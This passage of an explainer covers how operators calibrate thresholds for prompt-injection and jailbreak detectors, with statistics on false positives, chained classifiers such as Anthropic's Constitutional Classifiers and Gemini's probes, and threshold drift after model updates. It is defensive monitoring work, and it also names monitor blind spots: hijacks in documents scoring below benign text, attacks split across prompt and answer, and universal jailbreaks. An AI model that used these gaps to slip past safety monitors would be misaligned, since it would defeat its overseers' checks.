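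The rule comes from treating false flags like heads from a biased coin, since at a fixed threshold the detector either flags a benign input or doesn't. The measured share of false flags varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the true rate. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so two standard deviations come to 2√(p/n). Setting this equal to rp, the largest error the operator will accept, and solving for n gives the rule.

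Multiplying both sides by p gives np = 4/r², where np is the expected number of false flags in the sample. Accuracy depends only on that number. The error is about 50% with 16 false flags, 25% with 64 and 10% with 400.

| Target false-positive rate | Inputs for an error of 50% | Inputs for an error of 25% | Inputs for an error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
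| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

A measured false-positive rate can match its target by chance when it is based on only a few false positives. Berlin set a threshold for a 0.01% false-positive rate on credit-card transactions, then tested it on 139,315 legitimate transactions not used in the calibration. The detector flagged 13 of them, or 0.0093%, which is very close to the target. But with so few flagged, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

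The same uncertainty affects the choice of threshold, which depends only on the highest benign scores. In a calibration set of 10,000 benign inputs, about 100 score above a threshold set to flag 1% of them, so the false-positive rate is known to within about 20%. Only about ten score above a 0.1% threshold, and the error rises to about 63%. Better statistical methods hardly reduce this error. Berlin corrects for a slight bias in thresholds picked from sorted scores, but with 50,000 inputs and a 0.1% target, the correction changes the estimate by about 0.6%, while the sampling error is about 28%.

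A calibration set drawn from live traffic will contain a few attacks. A sample of 64,000 requests from the invented service would include about six, and leaving them in would push the threshold slightly too high. Reading the hundred or so highest-scoring requests and removing any attacks found there is enough, because attacks with low scores barely affect the threshold.

### Why correlated requests count for less

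The rule assumes that inputs are independent, but live requests come in groups of similar ones. An office worker may paste the same manual into twenty requests, and a company's software may send thousands built from one template. If the detector wrongly flags one of these, it will probably flag the others as well, so the twentieth request adds little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If requests come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's decisions on two requests in the same group, then a sample of n requests is worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlation is 0 if the decisions are independent and 1 if the detector always flags all of a group or none of it.

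If the 64,000 requests came from 3,200 users with 20 requests each, and ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 4.8. The sample would be equivalent to about 13,300 independent requests, and the error would be 55% instead of 25%. If ρ were 1, the sample would be equivalent to only 3,200 independent requests, with about three false flags among them.

Sampling more users over several weeks reduces the problem. Keeping only one request per user removes this correlation, but light users count as much as heavy ones, so the result is no longer the false-positive rate per request. An operator who needs that rate can keep all the requests and estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's requests together.

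### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Even a large sample gives the wrong threshold if it comes from the wrong source. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internals and one based on perplexity, each on four chat models. They set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. They then applied them to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot.

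| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target. The same number exceeded it on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. MTK, which compares a new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts at successive layers of the model, flagged 2.3 to 5.4 times as many benign prompts as intended.

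The source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number. A set of 200 is small, and by Berlin's rule it leaves an error of about 63% at a 5% target. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could account for rates only up to about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Hidden attacks among the real users' prompts are also unlikely to explain the high rates, because removing the WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

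Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold that only 5% of them exceed is too low for a chatbot. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because their benign reference prompts also include Dolly prompts, which makes other Dolly prompts look especially harmless. That can't explain the perplexity detector's result, because it uses no reference prompts and still flagged at least 12%.

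Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. An operator without its own traffic should therefore start with a collection of real users' prompts. Neither collection represents every service. WildChat's benign labels also come from an automatic process, so some of its "false positives" may be real attacks.

Once the service is live, the operator can measure the false-positive rate directly by running the detector for a while with only logging enabled. Attacks are so rare that the share of requests flagged is almost equal to the false-positive rate. At the invented service's 0.1% setting, the detector would flag about 1,070 requests a day, or 0.107%, so the operator could rule out a rate of 0.5% without labelling any requests. One day's traffic would contain about 1,000 false flags, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error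 of about 6% if the requests were independent, but a full week would also cover people who use the service only at weekends. The flagged share is a less accurate estimate at the 0.01% setting, where a third of the flags are attacks and someone has to read the flagged requests to identify the false positives. The detector would not protect the system during the trial.

### The detection rate after recalibration

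Correcting the threshold to reduce false positives also sharply reduced detection. With the Dolly threshold on Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve attack families, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the threshold on ToxicChat, the false-positive rate fell to 5.4% and average detection fell to 57.0%. Detection by GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples, fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral.

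The losses were very uneven. One attack family, SAA, adds an engineered string to a harmful request. After recalibration, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks on Llama 2 and 0.2% on Llama 3, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.918. On Mistral, it caught every SAA attack but only 10.8% and 12.4% of the attacks in two other families, with AUROCs above 0.92. An operator who looked only at the average could not tell which attacks were getting through.

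Some of these failures depend on a small difference in the threshold. When the false-positive rate on Llama 2 rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of the SAA attacks rose from 11.4% to 100%. In an evaluation set of 500 benign prompts, that increase in false positives is only 11 prompts. The SAA attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, so sampling error in the calibration set could determine whether the detector caught nearly all of them or very few.

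Detectors miss more attacks when the false-positive limit is stricter. At a target rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use model internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, on any of the chat models. These tests used published jailbreaks that had not been adapted to the detectors.

### Hard benign inputs

The mix of topics in the traffic also affects the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to detect prompt injections. On ordinary test data, it reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of benign inputs. They tested it at the same threshold on harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects. It flagged 31.4% of the 872 prompts from three public collections and 48.1% of the 600 they had written.

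The source made a large difference even among prompts on similar subjects. The classifier flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were only 68 Dolly prompts and the training data included paraphrases of other Dolly prompts. Still, Dolly also gave misleadingly low thresholds in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues.

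Moving the threshold could not solve the problem. In one training run, 32.1% of the hard benign inputs scored 0.9 or higher, well inside the range of the attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for five versions of the classifier, each trained with a different random seed. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on the prompts from public collections averaged 22.6% across the five versions.

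They also retrained the classifier with 419 extra hard benign examples like those they had written. The false-positive rate on their own prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the prompts from public collections it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. An operator that writes its own examples for both retraining and testing could easily believe it had solved the problem.

A new group of users can have a similar effect. DistilBERT, another small model that Shire and Kim fine-tuned, flagged 0.2% of benign medical texts, 1.0% of financial ones and 25.4% of legal ones at the same threshold. The legal figure varied widely between training runs, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies also flagged 25.2% of the legal texts. A company that opened its assistant to the legal department could see many more false alarms without changing the detector.

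None of these figures estimates the false-positive rate of a live service. Shire and Kim built their sets as stress tests and state that the effect on real traffic depends on how much of it resembles them. If h is the share of hard benign inputs in the benign traffic, the overall rate is

(1 − h) × 1.2% + h × 31.4%.

That gives 1.5% when h is 1%, 4.2% when h is 10%, and 16.3% when h is 50%, which might be realistic for a security company's support assistant. An operator can estimate h by reading a few hundred random requests.

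The classifier's precision fell from 89.3% to 7.0% as attacks became rarer. This drop follows from a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, close to the rate on ordinary test data, and the hard benign inputs did not contribute to it. If 10% of the benign traffic were as hard as the prompts from public collections, precision with 999 benign inputs per attack would be about 2%.

### A frozen threshold and different attacks

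*Confidently Wrong* examined what happens when an operator keeps the same threshold while the attacks and their surroundings change. It tested three published classifiers and a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which judged whether each input contained an injection. For each detector, it fixed the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on 399 benign prompts, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate.

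The direct injections in the table below came from the same collection as the benign prompts used to set the threshold. The hijacks were instructions, placed inside emails or tables, that change what the model does but contain nothing harmful. The last column covers benign prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Hijacks missed | Benign documents flagged | Benign trigger-word prompts flagged |
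|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 53.2% | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 83.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 as judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, the three published classifiers missed more than half of the direct injections even before the traffic changed. All four detectors did well on jailbreaks and badly on hijacks, so an operator who tested only jailbreaks would have overrated them. The thresholds were imprecise, because only about four of the 399 benign prompts scored above each one, but that imprecision is too small to explain the rise from 1% to 46%.

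The judge missed hijacks largely because its threshold was too high for documents. Its AUROC on hijacks was 0.909, so it usually scored a document with a hijack above a benign one. But it generally scored documents lower than prompts, and at the old threshold it flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, a tenth of its false-positive budget. Recalibrating on benign documents would lower the threshold and catch more attacks, though the operator can't determine how many more from the AUROC.

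Recalibration would not fix ProtectAI-v2 here. Its AUROC on the hijacks was 0.424, so it tended to score attacks below benign documents. Raising the threshold until only 1% of benign documents exceeded it would make the classifier miss some of the attacks it still caught.

*Confidently Wrong* takes its title from the scores of the missed attacks, which averaged 0.01 or less. The paper treats these as misjudgements made with near certainty. However, the scores had to be low, because a classifier missed only attacks that scored below its threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028.

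### Good ranking and poor detection at 1%

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate, even if the operator sets the threshold perfectly. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors on 339 injections and 339 benign prompts that contained words typical of attacks. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.923 but caught only 23% of the injections at a false-positive rate of 1%. A fine-tuned DeBERTa had a lower AUROC, 0.878, but caught 35% at the same false-positive rate.

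They also tested the prompt-injection scanner from LLM Guard, a toolkit for protecting language-model applications, which runs ProtectAI's classifier. It caught none of the injections at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%. On a larger and more conventional set of 3,986 prompts, the same scanner caught 33% at a false-positive rate of 5%, more than either of the two detectors it was compared with. Good results on conventional prompts are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work for a service whose users often write about prompt injection.

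With 339 benign prompts, a 1% false-positive rate is about three prompts, so one unusual prompt can noticeably change the result. DeBERTa's 35% is an average over three versions trained on different samples, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. These figures don't show which detector is better.

The gap between good ranking and poor detection at 1% must come from the order of the scores, with a few benign prompts scoring higher than most of the attacks. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the gap largely to poor calibration, though they acknowledge that they did not study calibration directly. But they chose the threshold for the 1% result on the test data, so stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order would leave the detection rate the same. Only a change to the detector or its inputs can correct the order, whereas a new threshold could help the Qwen judge.

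### Estimating the attacks that nobody flagged

An operator can count false alarms by reading the requests that the detector flags, but missed attacks are scattered among all the requests it lets through. At the 1% setting, the invented service misses 10 attacks per million requests, so reviewers who read 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests would expect to find about three. Finding three would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 29 misses per million, and finding none would be consistent with a rate of up to 10 per million. One analyst reading 100 requests a day would need 3,000 working days to complete the review.

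Reviewers can find more attacks for the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed attacks are often more common. They then have to weight the results, because the sample no longer resembles the traffic. To estimate the miss rate, they multiply the fraction of reviewed requests in each score band that were attacks by that band's share of the traffic, then add the results for all bands.

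Suppose six of the service's ten misses per million fall in the 1% of traffic just below the threshold. The operator has time to review 6,000 requests, which would take its two analysts 30 working days. They read 5,000 requests from this band and 1,000 from the remaining 99%. In the band, 600 requests per million are attacks, so they would expect to find three in the 5,000. If they do, the estimate for the band is 1% × 3/5,000, or six per million requests overall, which is correct. A random sample of 6,000 would most likely have contained no misses.

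However, the other four misses per million still go undetected. Finding no attack among 1,000 requests from the rest of the traffic only rules out rates above about 3,000 per million, whereas finding none in a random sample of 6,000 would have ruled out rates above about 500. If the analysts found one attack in the rest, its weight would raise the estimate by 990 per million. Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds examples to learn from, but it gives a weaker upper limit on the total.

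How well the method works depends on the attack family. The SAA attacks on Llama 2 that MTK missed would be easy to find, because nearly all of them scored just below the threshold. The hijacks that ProtectAI-v2 missed would be much harder to find, because they tended to score lower than ordinary documents. The operator can therefore also define bands by something other than the score, such as whether a request can move money or send data out, and sample those more heavily. Every request needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for requests that had none.

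Reviewers' mistakes can also outnumber the real misses. When Shire and Kim had a second person independently label 200 hard benign inputs, the two reviewers disagreed about whether an input was benign in one case (0.5%). Ordinary traffic should be easier to judge, but even if reviewers mistook only one benign request in 1,000 for an attack, a review of 300,000 requests would produce about 300 supposed misses alongside the three real ones. A second person should therefore check every supposed miss before it enters the estimate, which adds little time to a review of that size.

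## What does chaining two detectors gain?

A chain lets an operator use a detector that would be too slow or too expensive to run on every input. The first detector screens every input at a loose threshold, and the slower or more expensive one then scores only the inputs that the first flagged. The system acts on an input only if both detectors flag it.

Suppose the cheap detector flags 5% of benign inputs and 98% of attacks, and the costly one flags 1% of those benign inputs and 95% of those attacks. The chain's false-positive rate is 5% × 1% = 0.05%, and its detection rate is 98% × 95% = 93.1%. On an average day, the invented service with its million requests would get these results:

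| | Benign requests | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After the cheap detector | about 50,000 | 98 | 0.2% |
| After the costly detector | about 500 | 93 | 16% |

Only about 5% of the traffic reaches the second detector. If the first detector costs a hundredth as much per request as the second, the chain costs 1% + 5% = 6% of what it would cost to run the second detector on all traffic.

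The first detector, which uses less computing time than the second, can be allowed to flag 50,000 harmless requests because each flag leads to a little more computing instead of a refusal. Attacks are also about 20 times as common among the flagged requests as in the full traffic, which makes them easier for the second detector to pick out. Even so, the chain flags 593 requests a day, about three times as many as the service's two analysts can read.

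### Why the published rates can't simply be multiplied

The 1% and 95% in the example are the second detector's rates on the inputs that the first one sends it. A provider's published rates usually come from a full test set, and multiplying those can be very misleading because the inputs that reach the second detector are unusually difficult. For example, a harmless question about malware that fools the first detector may well fool the second.

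Suppose the second detector flags 1% of benign inputs. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the chain flags 0.05% of benign inputs. But if every benign input that the second detector would flag is also among the 5% that the first one flags, the chain flags the full 1%. In the example service, these rates would produce 500 and 10,000 false alarms a day, respectively. Overlap affects the detection rate much less. If the detectors separately catch 98% and 95% of attacks, the chain catches between 93% and 95%, however their misses overlap.

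Tests by one developer, Anthropic, suggest that difficult inputs collect at the second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that the company built to block questions about making weapons. Its first detector, a linear probe on the model's activations, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers that needed more compute did.

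The operator should therefore set the first detector's threshold, run benign traffic through it, and measure the second detector on the inputs that the first passes on. By Berlin's rule, measuring a 1% rate with a relative error of 25% takes 6,400 benign inputs. Since only 5% of benign inputs reach the second detector, the operator needs to start with 128,000. Measuring the chain's 0.05% rate directly takes the same number, so a chain doesn't reduce the amount of benign data needed. If the operator later changes the first detector's threshold, the second receives a different mix of inputs and must be measured again.

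### Flagging when either detector fires

An operator can also act when either detector flags an input, which raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. If the second detector flags 1% of the benign inputs and 95% of the attacks that the first one clears, the combined false-positive rate is 5% + 95% × 1% = 5.95%, and the detection rate is 98% + 2% × 95% = 99.9%. The invented service would miss one attack every ten days instead of about seven a day, but it would have 59,500 false alarms a day instead of 500. The second detector, which needs more compute, would also have to score 95% of the traffic.

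Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers worked this way. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer as the model produced it (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Either could block the exchange. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of rules on allowed and forbidden content, which a language model uses to generate the classifiers' training examples.

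The gain depends on the two detectors missing different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues later found two groups of attacks that got past both classifiers, because the prompt and the answer could each look harmless on its own. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and answer together.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The first generation's results come from several versions and tests. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

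People also tried to break the system by hand, which is called red-teaming. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 participants, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the test questions.

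For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
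|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Most of the saving between the two chains comes from screening with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. In the chain of two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that chain uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it for screening. With a probe in front, 5.5% of traffic went on to the classifier, which takes about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of 0.43, the same ratio that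 Cunningham and colleagues report.

The computing used by the first detector matters at least as much as the share of traffic it passes on. If the first detector uses a third as much computing as the second, chaining them can never save more than two thirds of the computing needed to run the second on all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

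In the final design, the probe's score still counts after an exchange reaches the classifier, so the two detectors don't form a strict chain. The system combines their scores as logits, or log-odds, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Suppose the probe puts the probability that an exchange is harmful at 0.8 and the classifier puts it at 0.3. Their logits are 1.39 and −0.85, and the weighted sum is 0.38, which corresponds to a probability of 0.59, so a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score. The combination worked well in tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, where the probe and the classifier agreed with each other less than two classifiers did.

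The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. About 0.9% of the exchanges that the probe passed to the second detector would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count everything the system would have refused, including any real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals cannot be higher. The company also advertises an 87% fall from the first generation's 0.38%, which is a generous comparison because the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the table. Two of the newer designs refused less than the final one. The measurements come from different models and periods, so even these differences are uncertain.

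Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found no universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to discover. A single discovery is too little evidence that this design is stronger than the others. At the old design's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would produce at most one such vulnerability about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed half of the questions and raised the rewards between the first two campaigns and the last two.

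### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have tested how well Anthropic's classifiers resist attack, but the figures for refusal rates and compute use come from the company's own logs. In the bounty programmes, outside red-teamers attacked the classifiers, although an automatic grader run by Anthropic decided which attacks counted. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't report the results. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers judge papers without access to company traffic.

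Hours of bounty testing can also make a system seem safer than it is. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the chain of two classifiers, but experts working outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers, and flagged requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company expected rerouting in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that an immunologist triggered it with ordinary cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered it. These anecdotes can't establish a rate, and a rate per session isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05% per query, but they do show that the earlier figure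 can't be applied to a system with different rules.

Anthropic later rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, this cut biology-related switches to the other model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain because it leaves a safety margin around dangerous topics.

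### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The system clears prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. This avoids a second check on obvious attacks, but it also means that a harmless prompt with a very high score is flagged without one. The paper traces chains of this kind to a 2001 object detector by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, which discarded most of its candidates with tests that needed little computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which stops early on clear inputs and computes further terms only for ambiguous ones.

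To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates. A percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on harmless security questions. The chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, had quite different weaknesses:

| Test inputs | Probe's errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors |
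|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, and the best result came when the probe sent about 8% of inputs to Flash. A chain could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These two results probably come from different settings, because sending 8% of average-length inputs to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The improvement over Flash is less certain than the cost saving, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues identified the best setting on the test data.

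Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini. But these error rates come from test sets, not from the running service, and a language model rather than a human red team wrote the reworded attacks. The paper repeats its comparison of probe designs on public data with an openly available model, so outsiders could check that part, but it covers subjects such as news topics and ethics, not cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

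### Attacks that never reach the costly detector

A chain misses every attack that its first detector clears, however good the second one is. In the example, the chain misses 6.9 attacks a day, and two of those never reach the second detector. Suppose the operator adjusts the first detector to catch 99.5% of attacks, at which point it also flags 15% of benign inputs. If the second detector still catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the chain's detection rate rises only from 93.1% to 94.5%, while the second detector's workload triples. The first detector's misses matter little here because its 98% detection rate is high, but they matter much more when the rate is lower than the operator believes.

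For that reason, the smaller detector's threshold should come from attack examples rather than a false-positive budget. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their chain of two classifiers. They set the larger classifier to flag 0.1% of the WildChat prompts when run alone, then set the smaller one's threshold low enough to flag "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. They don't give the exact share, which is the most important number for judging this objection.

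An operator can measure the share of attacks that the first detector misses, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the detector flags 196 of 200 test attacks, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The estimate also applies only to the attack families in the test. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts. In a chain that cleared everything below that probe's threshold, almost none of the long attacks would have reached the language model. The probe they chose instead missed 3.0% of the long attacks.

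A detector that uses little compute can also check an exchange more than once. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring while the model writes its answer, so an exchange that starts innocently may still go to the classifier later. On the 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe and classifier chained together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute. Combining their scores evidently caught more extra attacks than the probe missed at the first stage. However, nobody had designed those recorded attacks to fool this probe.

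Another remedy is a detector outside the chain. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess conversations for harm after each reply and flag suspicious ones for later review without blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, by the company's figures for Fable 5, the assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a costlier classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with that classifier, so an attack that both fail to flag doesn't count as a miss. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* puts the added computing cost at under 2%.

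An operator without such a system could send the costly detector a random 1% of the requests that the cheap one clears. In the invented service, this would catch one of the cheap detector's usual misses only about every 50 days. But if someone found a new kind of attack that the cheap detector always cleared, and sent it 1,000 times in a day, the sample would include about ten copies.

Chaining detectors doesn't help with traffic that bypasses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Claude with the biology classifiers disabled. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Cunningham and colleagues had already found during red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

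## What happens to the threshold when a model is updated?

An update can make a well-chosen threshold unsuitable, because the same input may get a different score afterwards. This can happen with a new detector, a new version of the model it protects, or new settings and prompts around that model.

Retraining a detector changes its raw scores, so a score of 0.8 may become rarer or more common among harmless inputs. Cisco, which sells attack detection for AI systems, describes a customer who chose to block about one request in 1,000. After a retrain, the same threshold might block one in 200 or one in 20,000. For the invented service, which receives a million requests a day, that would mean roughly 5,000 or 50 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

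The operator may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, which scores text and images for harmful content, and warns that customers may need to recalibrate rules that use these scores. An operator that can't stay on one version can score the same few hundred prompts every day. A sudden change in their scores suggests that the provider has changed the model.

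Updating the protected model affects a detector most when the detector reads that model's activations, as a linear probe does. A classifier that reads only the prompt gives that prompt the same score whichever model answers. A classifier that also reads the answer, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, may give different scores because the new model words its answers differently.

Settings can change the activations too, even without retraining. Software usually wraps each request in a chat template and adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Operators also quantise models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. If the template, system prompt or quantisation changes, a probe may receive different activations for the same request.

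### Frozen thresholds across 16 model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a fixed threshold performs when the protected model changes. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful requests, using 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. For each model, they set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts scored at or above it. They then replaced the model with its successor, kept the probe and threshold, and scored the same test prompts again.

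They tested 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them on a second collection of prompts, which makes 18 cases. In each case they divided the benign prompts between setting and testing the threshold in 1,000 different ways and averaged the results. They counted a threshold as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. Six of the cases show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
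|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 times | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 times | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
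| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first two rows use a different collection of prompts from the rest, so their detection rates aren't comparable with the others.

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives this increase as 17.4 times, not 15, because it averages the ratios from the individual divisions. In the invented service, 10,000 false alarms a day would become about 150,000. Detection also doubled, because the scores of harmful prompts rose too. Detection rose in all ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled, though by less in the other nine, so the operator would get many more false alarms but would not miss more attacks.

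The change in the last row is more dangerous. Detection fell by half, but so few benign prompts now reached the threshold that an operator watching the number of alerts might have taken the update for an improvement. This was the only one of the 18 cases in which the threshold became this much more permissive. When Shire and Kim had the probe read only the end of each prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, the threshold also became more permissive after the Llama and Qwen updates in the table. That comparison also changed the layer and the training settings, so it doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that an operator can't tell from an update's name whether the threshold will become more or less permissive.

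The study is less informative about how often updates damage the threshold. Eight of the nine updates in its first phase did, but most of those updates turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant. Few operators would make that change to a model with a live detector. In the second phase, three of nine updates damaged the threshold. Four of those nine replaced a released chat model with its successor, which is closest to what operators do, and two of the four damaged the threshold. Four cases are too few to give a rate, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

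### Why an AUROC check misses the damage

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 10 gives ten benign inputs the scores 1 to 9 and 12, and four attacks the scores 10, 11, 13 and 14. An update then raises or lowers every score by 3, and the operator leaves the threshold at 10.

| | Benign inputs flagged | Attacks flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |
| Every score 3 higher | 4 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |
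| Every score 3 lower | 0 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 0.95 |

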